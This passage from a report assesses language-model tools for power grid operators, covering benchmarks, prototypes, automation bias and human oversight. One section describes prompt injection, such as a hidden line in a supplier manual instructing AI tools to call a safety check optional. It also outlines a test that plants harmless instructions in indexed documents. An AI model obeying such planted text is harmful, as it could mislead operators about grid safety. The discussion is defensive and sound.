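| Abstention | Pass | The tool found a close match, so it had no reason to decline |
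| Consistency across rewordings | Pass, if every wording retrieves version 6 | A mixture of 15 and 30 minutes would expose the problem |
| Correctness | Fail, if the answer key follows version 7 | An answer key based on version 6 marks the answer right |
| Version check against the official register | Fail | Version 6 is no longer in force |

The answer key is a particular weakness, because test questions are easiest to write from the documents in the tool's index. Suppose the index holds 500 procedures, ten of them out of date, and the testers write one question from each. The tool could score 100% while giving wrong answers for 2% of the procedures. That exceeds the 1.4% limit in the earlier paperwork example, where mistakes matter much less.

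The best remedy is the comparison with the official register from the earlier safety case, provided the software also removes superseded versions before any search. This is more dependable than prompting the model to prefer recent documents, because the model can't use a passage it never receives. If two versions are valid, perhaps for different regions, the tool should show both and state where they differ. The screen could also display the version number, but only studies of operators can show whether they would notice an old one.

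### Why multiple-choice scores overstate readiness

The largest published test of power-sector knowledge comes from EPRI (2025), which had 94 experts write more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics. Models answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search, and finally wrote short answers of their own. EPRI ran each test three times per model.

Nine models scored between 76% and 86% on the multiple-choice questions from memory, according to EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 came first, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS came last. The others were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. For four models EPRI also gives scores in all three phases, with a hard question counting three times as much as an easy one:

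| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, with web search | Written answers, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

These models score nearly the same on the multiple-choice test, but on the written test the best model scores 15 points higher than the worst. On average, they score about 27 points lower without answer options to choose from.

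Lucky guesses explain little of this. If each question has four options and a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 88% corresponds to knowing 84%, so guessing adds only four points. Seeing the options probably raises the score more, because a model that couldn't produce "15 minutes" unaided may still pick it out from 15 seconds, 15 minutes, 15 hours and 15 days. Operators' questions don't come with options. The right answer is also normally among the options, so the format doesn't reward a model for recognising that it lacks the information. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) likewise concludes that multiple-choice scores overstate real-world performance.

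EPRI reports that top models scored between 46% and 71% on expert-level written questions. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports a lower top score of 63%, for GPT-5, and scores between 46% and 59% for the other four models, including Perplexity's Sonar Pro. In both reports, the best model got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

Averages also hide differences between topics. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) reports preliminary EPRI results in which models averaged 96% on easy questions about outage coordination and 52% on hard ones. On voltage management, they averaged 96% and 66%. On emergency operations, they did worse on easy questions (48%) than on hard ones (82%), which suggests that some of these groups contain only a few questions.

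The models answered from memory or the open web, not from a utility's own procedures, so these figures don't measure the error rate of a retrieval tool. The models should do much better with the right passage in the prompt, but EPRI hasn't yet shown by how much. *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which EPRI updates with results as new models come out, still lists retrieval-augmented tools and pilots with utilities as future work.

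### Questions with false premises or no answer

*ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), one of two academic question sets that cover similar ground, is a benchmark for power dispatch. Its 1,371 questions are split almost evenly among general knowledge, dispatch, monitoring and black start, according to the *Elecbench PESGM2025 Poster* (2025). GPT-4 helped write the questions, and experts revised them. Some describe invented situations or things that don't exist, to test whether a model answers as if they were real.

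ElecBench grades answers on six dimensions: factuality, logicality, expressiveness, stability, security and fairness (*Elecbench PESGM2025 PPT*, 2025). Separate scores are useful, whereas a combined score would let good expression offset factual errors.

The other set is PowerGridQA (Hannaan and colleagues, IEEE Access, 2026). *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of domain knowledge built from authoritative public texts and, in a comparison of datasets, says it lacks tasks that require a model to search for evidence and reason over it.

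Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their 200 questions by hand because questions written with a model's help may carry over that model's assumptions. Forty test whether a model abstains when it lacks the information to answer. One of these asks which way power flows along a line but gives only the voltage magnitudes at its two ends, when the direction depends on the voltage angles. Another 40 test false premises, such as an unreliable report that a line outage has cut off part of the network. The remaining 120 cover calculations, network connections and operating limits.

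Ten models answered without tools or documents, and 39% of their answers were correct. That average says little about the best current tools, because it includes small models such as Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-5.4 scored 73.5%, GPT-5.1 61% and Qwen3.5-27B 55%. (The others were GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.)

The abstention results matter most for a control room. Across all ten models, 78% of responses to answerable questions were correct, but models correctly abstained in only 41% of responses to unanswerable ones. If 5% of operators' questions have no answer in the procedures and a tool wrongly answers 59% of those, about 3% of all questions get an unsupported answer. That is twice the earlier limit for paperwork, even if the tool makes no other mistakes. GPT-5.4 did much better, with 87.5% correct on the two kinds of question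 combined. The prompts also didn't encourage models to abstain, as a real tool's instructions would.

Chowdhury and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 verified data on the network's connections and repeated the 40 questions on that subject. Its score rose from 70% to 97.5%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Most of the gain came on questions that had required the model to recall the layout of a standard test network. This is good evidence for giving a model the facts instead of relying on its memory. However, because the researchers selected and verified the data themselves, the test did not cover the search step, where the model could be given a superseded procedure. One error in 40 is also consistent with a true error rate as high as 11%.

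### Finding evidence and querying data

PowerBench includes the search. Its synthetic records cover 761 devices over two years, with 13.35 million hourly sets of readings and 24,939 documents. A model gets a question, tools for searching, reading and calculating, and a budget of 50 tool calls and five minutes. The 300 questions are of three kinds. In some, the model starts from an inspection report and works out what happened to the device afterwards. In others it re-applies a judgement rule under the conditions that a fault report describes. The hardest ask it to compare several devices. An answer counts only if every part of it is right:

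| Model | After an inspection | Re-applied rule | Comparison of devices | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.0% | 88.9% | 48.7% | 74.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 88.9% | 0.7% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 55.0% | 82.2% | 2.0% | 46.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 45.5% |
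| MiniMax-M3 | 15.0% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Llama-4-Maverick, which scored 80% on EPRI's multiple-choice questions, made very few tool calls here and retrieved almost no evidence. A model can evidently answer many power-system questions correctly and still retrieve information very poorly.

Wang and colleagues also recorded every step, which shows where the other models failed. On the re-applied rules, Qwen3.8-Max found 91% of the sources it needed, so better search would help it very little. It read only 41% of the required evidence because about four in five of its tool calls failed. On the comparisons, 97% of Kimi-K3's tool calls worked and it read 68% of the evidence, yet it got only 2.7% of the answers right, so more reliable tools would do little for it.

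The tasks resemble a maintenance engineer's work more than a system operator's, and the readings are historical. The records are also tidier than real ones because the researchers generated the documents and readings from one set of rules to keep them consistent. The benchmark therefore doesn't test conflicts such as those between two versions of a procedure. Wang and colleagues caution against treating the scores as the accuracy a utility could expect.

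In the best result so far for database queries, all 64 test queries were correct, but the task was narrow. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at the US laboratory PNNL that turns plain-language questions about heatwaves and cold spells into queries in SQL, the standard database language. An engineer can read each query, and ordinary software draws the charts.

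By the earlier $3/n$ rule, that result would put the error rate below about 5% if the 64 queries were independent. But they consist of two question patterns repeated for 16 regions and two types of weather, so they are closer to two independent trials than to 64. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that more varied wordings need further investigation. They also report that the tool's output sometimes broke off early. An operator could then mistake a partial list of overloaded lines for a complete one.

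These results do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all launched or announced in September 2026. Neither PowerBench nor PS-HalluBench tested any Claude model. Newer models would probably score higher on questions that are hard because they require knowledge or reasoning, but they would still give the wrong time for line B if the search returned only version 6. None of the scores above is specifically for questions about NERC's reliability standards.

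### Prototypes for the control room

NREL's eGridGPT is the best-documented design for a control room assistant. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that interprets the operator's typed question using streamed measurements, the state estimate and the contingency analysis, then proposes actions. Before the operator sees these proposals, the system tests each one on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and keeps only the workable ones. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communication link, and run the simulation again. A final filter removes anything that could cause a major outage, and the operator reviews the remaining options and decides.

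The model is meant to learn in three stages: general power engineering, then procedures and standards from NERC and other bodies, then the utility's own documents and data. Choi and colleagues note that NERC's standards alone run to 1,926 pages, so faster access would help. They use only open models that a utility can run on its own machines, partly to comply with cybersecurity rules.

The simulation can show that a proposed action would overload a line, but it can't detect the wrong time limit for line B, because nothing in a simulator indicates which version of the procedure is in force.

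Choi and colleagues planned to test eGridGPT on the exam that NERC's certified operators have to pass, but they report no score. Their one result is on matching equipment names between the live model of a grid and the model that planners use. The two often have different names for the same equipment, and matching them takes staff several weeks. An open language model, Mistral 7B, produced matches within a minute. A simulation based on these matches gave nearly the same power flow on one major path, and nearly the same frequency at one point, as the live model did.

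The time saved is useful, but Choi and colleagues don't report what share of the matches were right. Two quantities can agree closely even if some matches are wrong, because mislabelling a small generator elsewhere would barely change the flow on a major path. The result also doesn't show whether operators get correct answers to their questions, or whether the filter stops dangerous recommendations.

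In a sample answer in slides from NREL (2025), one wrong word changes the meaning of correct data. The question is how far the flow on a transmission path can rise, and the answer is that it "can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW", with a rating of 3,675 MW. The flow could rise *by* roughly 1,224 MW before reaching the rating (the exact difference is 1,222 MW, which may be due to rounding). As written, the answer describes an increase to half the present flow. A test that checked whether the right number appeared in the answer would have passed it, although most operators would see what it meant and the slide may be only a mock-up.

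PNNL's *Connecting Minds* (Chen and Anderson, 2025) proposes twenty applications of language models for utilities, five in each of four groups: power system operations, asset management, planning and analytics, and energy management and protection. It describes the motivation, approach, sample inputs and outputs, and expected benefits of each. (PNNL's website dates the report August 2025, but a PNNL announcement on the science news site AZoM mentions a report on this subject from May.) The report helps a utility choose what to try, but its sample outputs don't measure reliability. According to the announcement, PNNL and Amazon Web Services will test AI tools in PNNL's operations centre, including "neuro-symbolic" tools that combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge such as the physics of power flow.

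CleanTechnica (2024) reported that PNNL's earlier prototype ChatGrid, which answers questions with pictures of the grid, ran on synthetic data. EPRI now has an application, aLLarMa, that answers questions about live alarms and network data. EPRI (2026) says that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". Separation can stop a model from inventing a reading, but the tool can still fetch the wrong data, such as alarms since midnight when the operator asked for those since the storm began. A claim to have eliminated errors needs to be supported by a measured error rate for each type of question.

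### Untrusted text in retrieved documents

A language model receives its instructions, the operator's question and the retrieved passages as one run of tokens, so it can't reliably distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow. Anyone who can add text to the documents can exploit this through prompt injection. For example, a supplier's manual might contain a line, invisible on the printed page, instructing AI tools to describe a safety check as optional. Researchers have also found in tests that people could induce models to give guidance contrary to reliability standards.

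Indexed documents can mislead without anyone intending it. The search can rank an invented line rating from a training exercise, or a colleague's guess in an old email, above the official rating. Web search brings in far more text that nobody at the utility has vetted, and it raised scores in EPRI's multiple-choice tests by at most four points, so a tool for answering questions about procedures has little reason to use it.

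The grid operator can limit the index to documents a named person has approved, and keep emails and supplier material in a separate, clearly labelled collection. The usual access rules for confidential documents still apply to both collections. Meng and colleagues include checks for prompt injection among the records that should accompany a model's work. A read-only connection also limits the damage a manipulated tool can do.

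Testers can plant harmless instructions in indexed documents, such as one to end every answer with the word "heron", and count how often the tool follows them. If it never does in 300 independent trials, the $3/n$ rule gives a rate below 1%. But an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works, so controlling what enters the index is a more dependable protection than a good score on this test.

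## Studies of operators working with automated advice

Benchmarks measure how often a tool is wrong, but the number of errors that reach the grid also depends on how many the operators catch. The earlier calculations assumed that operators catch 80% of errors. Researchers have measured catch rates in other kinds of work, and several are well below 80%. There are very few measurements from grid control rooms.

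### Why people accept wrong advice

In the earlier example, the tool wrongly clears line A for maintenance because it found line B's winter rating. Even if another screen shows the correct rating, operators can still go wrong in three ways. Some never open that screen. Some open it, notice that the correct rating is lower and decide that the tool must have newer information. Others look at the lower rating but don't take it in. All three are automation bias, but they need different remedies. Putting the correct rating next to the tool's answer would help the first group but might do nothing for the third.

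In each case the operator acts on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the tool gave no warning. Cummings (2004), in a paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support, attributes commission errors to people's tendency not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution. Time pressure makes this tendency worse.

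Operators develop habitual acceptance, or complacency, after good experience with a system. An operator who has checked 200 answers without finding a mistake may reasonably feel that checking wastes time. By the $3/n$ rule, though, 200 clean answers only show that the error rate is below 1.5%, which is about twenty times the earlier limit for switching questions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

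Relying on a tool can also reduce situational awareness, which is the operator's knowledge of what the grid is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those with poor situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept while the system worked. When a system makes the decisions and people only watch, they process the information passively and have to rebuild their understanding when they take over.

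The effects of automation also depend on which part of the job it does. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. Automation helped most when the computer carried out actions, but this made recovery harder when the automation failed. When the computer chose between options, workload fell and situational awareness improved. When person and computer generated options together, performance was worse than when either did it alone. This last result raises a concern about assistants that suggest switching options alongside the operator's own, although it comes from one laboratory task.

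The human-factors chapter of NERC's November 2024 white paper draws on work by Endsley and Kiris and by Cummings, and warns that a person in the loop may be there in name only. An operator with ten seconds to approve a dispatch change and nothing to compare it with is in that position. The best-known examples are military. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft. In a 2017 account from CNAS, a US defence think tank, a specialist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot describes how hard it can be to prepare for and perform the role that automation leaves to people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the US Navy's AEGIS system to show how an organisation's policies and procedures can cause automation bias. Grid companies also set such policies, such as how many recommendations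 one operator must review in an hour.

### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The software that should have warned operators was not working at two control centres, and the operators at one didn't know this.

The first was at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. According to BTW Media's retelling of the official chronology, the utility's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14. The grid was still within its limits, and FirstEnergy didn't lose its first high-voltage line to contact with a tree until 15:05:41. That left nearly 52 minutes to find the fault before it mattered. But the operators' screens still worked, and with no new alarms, the grid appeared to be running normally.

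The second was at the Midwest operator, which oversaw the wider region. Its state estimator should have run every five minutes, but an analyst who had worked on it that day didn't fully restore it. "Thinking the system had been successfully restored, the analyst went to lunch," investigators wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Without a current estimate of the grid's state, the region's contingency analysis couldn't show how dangerous the next line failure would be.

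People at neighbouring organisations telephoned FirstEnergy's operators about lines that seemed to have tripped. When a neighbouring utility asked about one of these lines, FirstEnergy's staff found no alarm for it and replied that they had seen nothing. The alarm system was broken, but they took the absence of an alarm as evidence against the caller's correct report. More lines failed over the next hour, and soon after 16:05 the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop.

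The utility could have prevented the cascade by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Its operators would have had to cut off customers when their screens showed few signs of trouble.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy first among its groups of causes. The utility didn't routinely use effective contingency analysis, and it had no procedure to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That seems right, because software will sometimes fail and FirstEnergy had no arrangement that would have made the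 failure obvious.

The blackout illustrates errors of omission better than errors of commission, because no AI gave anyone bad advice that day. A language model that summarises alarms would make errors of omission harder to notice, because it is designed to leave out most alarms. When an alarm is missing from the summary, operators can't tell whether the model left it out as unimportant, misread it or never received it. The screen could show how many alarms arrived, how many the summary covers and when the last one came in. Engineers could also send a harmless test alarm every few minutes and have a separate warning sound if it doesn't appear in the summary.

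### Trials with control-room operators

One of the few published trials with working grid operators took place at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany. Its GridOptions tool checks for equipment overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes switching plans to relieve them. The tool isn't a language model, but operators must also judge its advice before they act. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room test with all eight senior operators who use the tool.

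Each operator first worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the congested hours and opening a drawing of a substation. Four completed every task without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task. The average score was 90 out of 100, while trust in AI tools averaged only 69. Three operators, two chosen for their excellent scores, then worked freely on some broader tasks. They rated the tool's usability at 92 and the workload as minimal.

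These usability results are good for a new tool, but they don't measure whether operators notice when it is wrong. Viebahn and colleagues point out that the tests included no situation in which the AI gave a poorer solution, and they say that high workload or stress might change the outcome.

The expected sequence in the trial ended with the operator opening the substation drawing to see exactly which equipment to switch. Operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the switching actions. The study describes this as a slight variation in an otherwise consistent pattern, but it could affect safety because the drawing is where an operator would have seen any unexpected switching action in the plan.

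Planting errors would have given some evidence of how often operators catch them, but eight operators are too few for a firm answer. Even if each operator had faced one planted error and caught it, the true catch rate could still be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 80% with the same confidence would take 14 catches in 14 independent trials, or more trials if any error were missed.

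Other European work has mostly produced designs and test plans. RTE, the French grid operator, helped develop the ideas in *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), which proposes an assistant that exchanges information with the operator in both directions. The paper leaves building and benchmarking the first complete assistants to later work. In a related proposal from the same group, the AI raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in its next actions is low, giving the operator time to understand the problem before taking over. This would address the slow recovery that Endsley and Kiris measured, provided that the AI's confidence reliably predicts its errors.

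*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts an AI agent trained to run a grid by itself to advise an operator instead. The agent suggests several switching actions, and the operator compares them and confirms one before anything changes. Suggestions arrive in less than three seconds, which gives the operator more time to check them unless managers respond by shortening the time allowed for the decision.

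AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. Its evaluation plan includes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the EU's information service on research projects. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe how an interface could help operators learn as they work. The interface could require operators to give input before they see a recommendation, or show them patterns in their past decisions, such as accepting every plan that arrives late in a shift. Both ideas aim to reduce automation bias, and a simulator trial could compare them with an ordinary screen.

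In the United States, PNNL has concentrated on measurement methods. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe how to measure trust and workload when operators use a machine-learning assistant for contingency analysis. They tried the method with one pilot participant, enough to find faults in a screen but not to estimate an effect. In separate simulator training with four utilities, PNNL trainers periodically questioned operators to test their situational awareness. The same questions would work in a language model trial. For example, researchers might ask an operator who has just accepted a recommendation to say, without looking, which line is now closest to its limit.

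NREL's work on operators is mainly about design. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe how an operator reaches a decision and call human oversight crucial. In recognition-primed decision, a common model of expert decision-making, experienced people recognise a situation as familiar, recall the usual response and test it in their heads. A recommendation that appears before the operator has done this can replace the recognition step, so that the operator tests the tool's idea without forming their own. In the slides for *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) presents a newer alarm dashboard that runs on a utility's own computers. Choi reports no trial with operators there, but asks whether AI would have to follow NERC certification.

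Chemical plants have control rooms similar to those of power grids and are easier to simulate. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), two groups of participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Both groups had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and one also had a box of AI suggestions, which participants had to acknowledge before following. This design isolates the effect of the suggestions well. Researchers have to include some wrong suggestions to find out whether suggestions also mislead people.

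### Catch rates for wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied language model advice outside control rooms, asking 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some saw a model's verdict with an explanation, some saw passages from Wikipedia, and some had no help. The explanations raised accuracy from about 60% to nearly 75%, about as much as the passages did, and people worked faster with the explanations. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its explanations were right only about a third of the time, while people without help were right about half the time on the same claims, which is no better than guessing.

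Wrong advice can mislead trained professionals too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors, all trained in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only on those three cases, the drop there was about 23 percentage points.

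Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. It was not a language model. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. When it was correct, both groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time.

These rates would change the earlier requirements considerably. With two switching questions a day and one uncaught error allowed in ten years, the requirements are:

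| Share of errors caught | Highest error rate for the tool | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the earlier assumption) | 0.07% | 4,380 |
| 46% (most experienced radiologists) | 0.025% | about 11,800 |
| 33% (online workers, roughly) | 0.02% | about 14,700 |
| 20% (least experienced radiologists) | 0.017% | about 17,500 |

None of these figures transfers directly to a control room. A certified operator who can open the official rating with one click should do better than an online worker judging trivia. But 30% of the suggestions in the radiology test were wrong, and people stay more alert when errors are that common. An operator who sees one wrong answer in a thousand has far less reason to keep checking. The experiments are strong evidence against assuming 80% without a test, but they only weakly support any particular figure in its place.

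### Whether explanations help

Designers often respond to this problem by having the tool explain its answer. Cassiadoro and colleagues expect that showing how a risk tool reaches its result will help operators develop appropriate trust. This makes sense if a wrong answer comes with a visibly wrong explanation, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer too.

In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

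However, explanations did reduce overreliance in a study by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), which gave people mazes to solve with an AI's suggested exit. This happened on hard mazes when the explanation made a wrong suggestion much easier to spot. An explanation therefore helps when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer. For example, an operator who reads "Line B can take the flow because its rating is sufficient" has nothing to check, but one who reads "B would carry 800 megawatts; its rating in the July table is 600" can compare the two numbers in seconds.

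Even an explanation that operators can check does not protect them from an out-of-date source, such as version 6 of the overload procedure, unless the screen also shows whether the source is still in force.

Another approach is to show operators both sides of each option. GridOptions gives them evidence for and against several plans instead of a single recommendation, and its developers hope that this limits both too much and too little reliance. Si and colleagues had the language model argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they did no better overall than with the Wikipedia passages. Reading both sides also takes more time, which an operator may not have during a storm.

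### Operators without a tool also make mistakes

A fair comparison sets an operator who has a flawed tool against an unaided operator who also makes mistakes. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and that operators often have to combine the outputs of separate tools in their heads. In quiet periods, the work is repetitive and boring, and bored people make more mistakes. Operators' workload is also growing. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and information spread over more systems.

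*Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, a 2021 slide deck by Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, quotes a NERC statement that people often cite human error as the main cause of up to 80% of accidents in complex, high-risk systems. That figure depends heavily on what counts as human error. The 2003 blackout could be included because operators failed to act, or excluded because their software had failed. The 80% figure doesn't show that a tool would have prevented that share of accidents.

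In 2003, staff received several phone calls about different lines. A program that logged the calls and placed them on one map might well have helped them see the pattern. It would have needed no authority over the grid, and staff could easily have checked for mistakes by calling back.

Whether a tool helps overall depends on the errors people make with it and without it. With the tool, the share of wrong decisions is roughly

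$$e = p(1-c) + (1-p)r$$

where $p$ is the tool's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors that operators catch, and $r$ is the share of its correct answers that they wrongly reject. Suppose operators working alone get 3% of switching questions wrong. With a tool that errs 1% of the time, operators who catch only 40% of its errors and wrongly reject 0.5% of its correct answers, $e$ is about 1.1%. Even with strong automation bias, the tool removes nearly two-thirds of the mistakes.

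The tool can increase errors in emergencies. Suppose operators alone err 6% of the time in an emergency, while the tool errs 10% of the time and busy operators catch only 20% of its errors. With $r$ unchanged, $e$ is about 8.5%. If emergencies account for 1% of questions, the tool still cuts the average error rate from about 3% to 1.2%, but it makes the most dangerous 1% of decisions worse. The figures are invented, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern, with better results on average and worse results wherever the model was wrong. A trial therefore has to compare assisted and unassisted operators separately in normal conditions and in simulated emergencies.

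### What oversight needs in practice

If a dispatch recommendation arrives every five minutes and takes four minutes to check properly, checking all 288 in a day takes more than 19 hours, or four-fifths of one operator's time on every shift. Checking the answers to two switching questions a day, at ten minutes each, takes 20 minutes. Human review is therefore realistic for switching advice, but for dispatch it can cover only the unusual cases.

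Operators also need an independent source of information. FirstEnergy's operators compared the phone calls with an alarm log that had itself failed, so they could not use it to check the calls. For switching advice, the source could be contingency analysis with ratings from the official register, shown on the same screen as the answer. The system could also have operators enter their own expectation before seeing the answer, such as whether B can carry the flow. This takes extra time and operators may find it irritating, so it suits switching questions better than paperwork.

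A legal right to override a tool does little if operators must write a report each time they reject its advice but never when they accept it, because they soon learn that accepting is easier. Managers can reduce this imbalance by reviewing a random sample of both decisions. They also have to tolerate some refusals that turn out to be wrong and expensive. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. The same protection would make sense for an operator who follows procedure and rejects a recommendation that later proves correct.

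Training seems to work best when people experience the tool's failures. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and the doctors misled by ChatGPT had completed a course on AI. Other laboratory work suggests that a failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers does. A simulator session in which the tool confidently quotes the wrong rating is therefore likely to teach operators more than a lecture on hallucination. The effect probably fades, so trainers would have to repeat the session. PNNL is adding AI-literacy training to its work with operators. Planting errors in the tool's answers before and after such a course would show whether it changes what operators catch.

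Finally, operators have to keep the skill to do the job themselves, because they can't recognise a wrong answer if they no longer know what a reasonable one looks like. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change over the same months may explain the drop. Testing operators regularly without the tool, as proposed earlier, would give a grid company better evidence about its own staff.

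## Surveys and reports from grid operators that use these tools

Experiments last hours or days, so they can't show how operators treat a tool after a year of daily use. Grid companies that already run AI tools could learn this from their records, but their published accounts mostly describe plans and pilots, and many of the tools aren't language models.

### How widely grid companies use AI

An early NERC survey from 2024 drew 47 responses from industry experts. Of these, 53% said their company had an AI policy, 30% said their company banned public AI tools and 26% said it had in-house tools. Respondents also rated the adoption of particular uses from 0 to 5, with averages of 2.83 for load prediction and 1.08 for generating switching orders.

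Even if the 47 had been a random sample, the true share of companies with a policy could be anywhere from about 39% to 67%. Experts who answer a survey on AI probably work at companies more interested in it than most of the roughly 1,800 organisations NERC regulates, so the figures may well be too high for the industry as a whole.

The averages also don't show how the answers were distributed. A score of about 1 for switching orders could mean that nearly everyone chose 1, or that about ten respondents chose 5 and the rest chose 0. In the second case, some control rooms would already rely heavily on AI for one of the most dangerous uses.

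The difference between the two scores is more informative because it is large for a scale of this length. It suggests that companies adopt AI first where they have time to correct mistakes. But companies have used conventional machine learning to predict load for years, so the higher score for load prediction isn't evidence that control rooms use language models to forecast demand.

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey with a more useful scale, which separates applications "already in use" from those that respondents only consider a priority. The survey also covers machine learning of every kind. A December 2024 brochure from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, has the same broad scope and describes how mature these methods are and how far grid operators have adopted them. Its working group started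 in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and finished in mid-2024.

Later surveys mostly cover other topics. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that 94% of utility executives expect AI to contribute significantly to revenue growth within three years. IBM sells AI to utilities, and revenue expectations don't show whether a tool quotes the right line rating. But the finding is consistent with what Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI told the trade publication Utility Dive, that executives who were sceptical of AI five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects.

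About 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, technology companies and system operators discussed AI at a private meeting led by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative with partners including Terna, the Italian grid operator. The meeting's report doesn't attribute comments to anyone. This makes failures easier to admit, but readers can't tell whether a remark came from a company that runs a tool or one that sells it.

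### Language models on trial

The most candid company account comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes six projects, only one of them a chatbot. For the chatbot, PJM loaded its public manuals, its tariff and its operating agreement into Microsoft's Copilot Studio and let selected staff ask questions for several months. Staff had usually asked an expert colleague before then.

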